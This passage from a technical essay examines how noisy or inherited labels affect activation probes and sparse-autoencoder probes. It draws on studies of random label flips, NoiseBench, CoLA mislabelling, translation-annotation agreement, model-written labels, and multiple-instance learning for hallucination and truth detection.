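Some errors that depend on the text are less harmful. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, consider labellers who make more mistakes on borderline examples than on clear ones. They prove that, under a few further conditions, the ranking with the best AUC on these labellers' labels also has the best AUC on the correct labels. One condition is that every example's label carries some signal, which requires the chance of a wrong label if the example is positive and the chance if it is negative to add up to less than 1. Inherited labels violate this when the activations reveal the type of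 document, because a token without the concept in a positive document is certain to get the wrong label.

### Why random flips are a poor imitation

To test whether SAE probes cope better with wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped between 0 and 50 percent of the training labels in their 113 datasets, in 11 steps, and left the test labels unchanged. They compared logistic regression on ordinary activations with a probe on 128 latents from an SAE with about 16,000. They fixed both methods in advance because they couldn't reliably choose between methods using validation data with flipped labels.

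The SAE probe gave no meaningful improvement at any level of noise on Gemma 2 9B, although the researchers had hoped that a small set of meaningful latents would make a probe less likely to fit the errors. A repeat on Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusion.

This result doesn't extend to inherited labels. Random label flips don't depend on the text, so with enough examples the errors largely cancel out. Even with 40 percent of the labels flipped, the true concept still predicts the label best. Inherited errors, however, all go in one direction, and the topic predicts them. A closer imitation of inherited errors would start from texts with token labels, copy each document's label to all its tokens, train the probes on the copied labels and score them on the original token labels.

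Random flips can also be easier to cope with than the mistakes that people and models really make. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, collected several sets of labels for the names of people, places and organisations in the same 5,885 sentences. For each set, they also simulated errors that confused the same classes equally often, but on randomly chosen words. They then trained a model on each version and tested it on clean labels, where a model trained on clean data had an F1 of 94.0:

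| Source of the labels | Labelling error | F1 with real errors | F1 with simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 |

The labelling error is 100 minus the F1 of the labels themselves, counted by name. The model learned almost none of the simulated version of the experts' errors but many of the real ones, probably because real errors are plausible and tend to repeat. For example, a crowd worker labelled "Swiss" as a place, a mistake others could easily make. However, labels from a combination of rules and other models did slightly less harm than their simulated counterpart.

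### Wrong labels and easy cues in standard datasets

Datasets used to test probes also contain errors of this sort. CoLA labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed active on ungrammatical text and had an AUC of 0.76. They looked at sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical, and many seemed mislabelled, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco."

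They then had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B judge 1,000 random sentences. The majority vote differed from the label on 25 percent of them. In an earlier check by CoLA's creators, a vote among native speakers differed from the label on 13 percent.

Some of the difference is probably due to mistakes by the models. They rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is literary but good English. The three models may all tend to reject unusual word order, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

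On the sentences where the vote and the labels disagreed, the single latent matched the vote more often than a probe with 128 latents, and that probe matched the vote more often than logistic regression. The test favours any method that follows the labels loosely, so this ranking may not show that the latent is less affected by wrong labels. There are only two possible answers, so any answer that differs from the label on these sentences matches the vote. A coin toss would score 50 percent, and a probe that had learned the labels perfectly would score zero.

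Labels can also be correct but easy to predict for the wrong reason. One latent, which Kantamneni and colleagues classify as responding to text length, separated each of three news topics from its negative examples with an AUC of 0.988 to 0.991. A latent for a single topic couldn't do that for all three. Another latent, described as responding to strings of numbers, picked out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78.

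Logistic regression could find such problems without SAEs. It identified many of the same doubtful CoLA sentences. It also revealed the punctuation cue in the dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, once the researchers ran it on other text and looked at the highest-scoring tokens.

### Do people agree more about whole texts?

Document labels may be more reliable than token labels because annotators don't have to agree on where a concept begins and ends. If one annotator marks four tokens and another marks the same four plus two neighbours, they disagree on two token labels but agree on the document label.

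Other errors become more common as the unit gets larger. If a single mark makes a document positive, an annotator's mistaken marks are more likely to mislabel a longer document. The same happens with a feature's false positives when researchers take its maximum activation over a document. An annotator who wrongly marks 0.1 percent of tokens, independently, would mislabel most 1,000-token documents that lack the concept. Overlooked passages matter less, because a document loses its positive label only if the annotator misses every passage containing the concept.

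Translation errors provide some real evidence, because annotators mark them in the text and also judge the whole passage. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared human annotators with one another and with four language models. WMT23 and WMT25 are collections from a yearly translation competition, and the WMT25 annotators had a simpler scheme with fewer types of error. The table gives agreement as F1:

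| What the annotators had to agree on | WMT23, people | WMT23, model and person | WMT25, people | WMT25, model and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked errors, if they overlap at all | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| The exact characters marked | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Which passages have no errors | 0.10 | 0.00–0.15 | 0.47 | 0.05–0.37 |

Even when an overlap of one character was enough, two people's marks had an F1 of only about one half. But the last row shows that a label on a whole passage can be just as unreliable. Most of the passages are long, and one doubtful comma can decide whether a passage counts as free of errors. (F1 also tends to be low for rare classes, and few long translations are flawless, which may explain part of the 0.10.)

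Annotators also gave each WMT25 passage an overall score. For nearly all languages and types of text, agreement on these scores was below 0.667 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Alpha and F1 aren't comparable, so these results don't establish which unit is more reliable in general.

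Measured agreement also depends on the unit counted. In *NoiseBench*, the crowd workers' labels had an F1 of 92.3 when Merdjanovska and colleagues counted tokens and 63.4 when they counted whole names. Most tokens aren't part of any name, which probably raises the token score, and one wrong token makes a whole name count as wrong.

### Labels written by language models

Researchers increasingly have language models write the labels, as Obeso and colleagues did for made-up names and dates. They chose names, dates and citations partly because these have exact boundaries. Other fact-checking methods rewrite an answer as a list of separate claims, which makes it hard to trace a verdict back to particular tokens.

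Models can also put a correct token label in the wrong place, which can't happen with a document label. Almaghout and colleagues asked models for the position of each error as well as its text, but for every model at least 80 percent of the positions didn't match the text. They therefore searched for the quoted text and used the first match. If a word occurs twice and only the second use is wrong, this method labels the wrong token.

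A model that has low agreement with people isn't necessarily a worse annotator than a person. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested models on translation errors, propaganda techniques and mistakes in texts generated from data. The models agreed only moderately with human annotators but made errors about as often as skilled crowd workers.

The kind of error can matter more than the number. In *NoiseBench*, 45 percent of GPT-3.5's errors were words marked as names that weren't names, while 62 percent of the crowd workers' errors were missed names. In the AUC formula, the first kind of error raises *a* and the second raises *b*. Because names are rare among tokens, the same number of errors raises *a* much more than *b*.

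A systematic error can affect most of a dataset. About 60 percent of the translations into Egyptian Arabic in WMT25 were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators gave these a score of zero, as instructed, and their agreement with each other was above 0.90. Language models given the same instruction scored them highly because the meaning was right. The models' agreement with the human annotators was below zero, which is worse than chance.

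Using several of these models wouldn't have solved the problem, since they made the same mistake. A probe trained on their scores could learn to ignore the dialect and still do well on a test set those models had labelled. Only labels from another source would reveal the error.

### Learning token scores from document labels

Multiple-instance learning avoids inherited labels by treating each document as a bag of tokens. The document's label is positive if at least one token has the concept and negative if none does. In the example with five tokens in 100, every document's label is correct under this definition.

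*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) trains its detector, HaMI, on answers that each have a single label, correct or hallucinated. Training uses the k highest-scoring tokens of each answer. These tokens are the most likely errors in a hallucinated answer and the most likely false alarms in a correct one, where training lowers their scores.

The method depends on scoring the tokens before pooling. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) instead pools the activation vectors first and then scores the result once. This is enough to classify an answer, but it doesn't directly give a score for each token.

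Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use multiple-instance learning to find where a model represents a statement as true, false or neither (the last for statements about invented things, such as a city that doesn't exist). They first train a classifier on whole statements and use it to score the tokens. They then label the highest-scoring tokens in the positive statements as positive and all other tokens as negative, and train an ordinary linear classifier on these labels.

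The researchers must choose in advance what share of tokens to label as positive. In the example with five tokens in 100, a share of 10 percent would make at least half of the new positive labels wrong, and a share of 2 percent would miss at least three of the concept's five tokens. Both are still much better than inherited labels, 95 percent of which were wrong.

The researchers tested the method on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Probes trained on the last token did worse when applied to every token and scored by the highest result. The new method did about equally well either way and transferred better to statements on other subjects. Moving the model's activations along the "true" direction changed the probability of the correct ending relative to that of a random one. The standardised effect was 0.44,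 compared with 0.16 for a direction based on the difference in average activations and 0.41 for another older method.

The comparison across tokens isn't quite fair, because the older probes had never been trained on tokens in the middle of a statement. Besides a label for each statement, the new method also had a hint that most documents don't come with. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", it could only choose tokens from "Latvia", because nothing before that word makes the statement true or false.

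Without token labels, multiple-instance learning can settle on the wrong tokens. Suppose the concept is a threat of legal action, and every letter that contains one has the heading "Final notice", and no other letter does. A classifier that gives the heading a high score and the threat a low one would label every letter correctly. Marking the threats by hand in a few dozen letters would expose the mistake, as would testing the classifier on a few letters with the heading but no threat.
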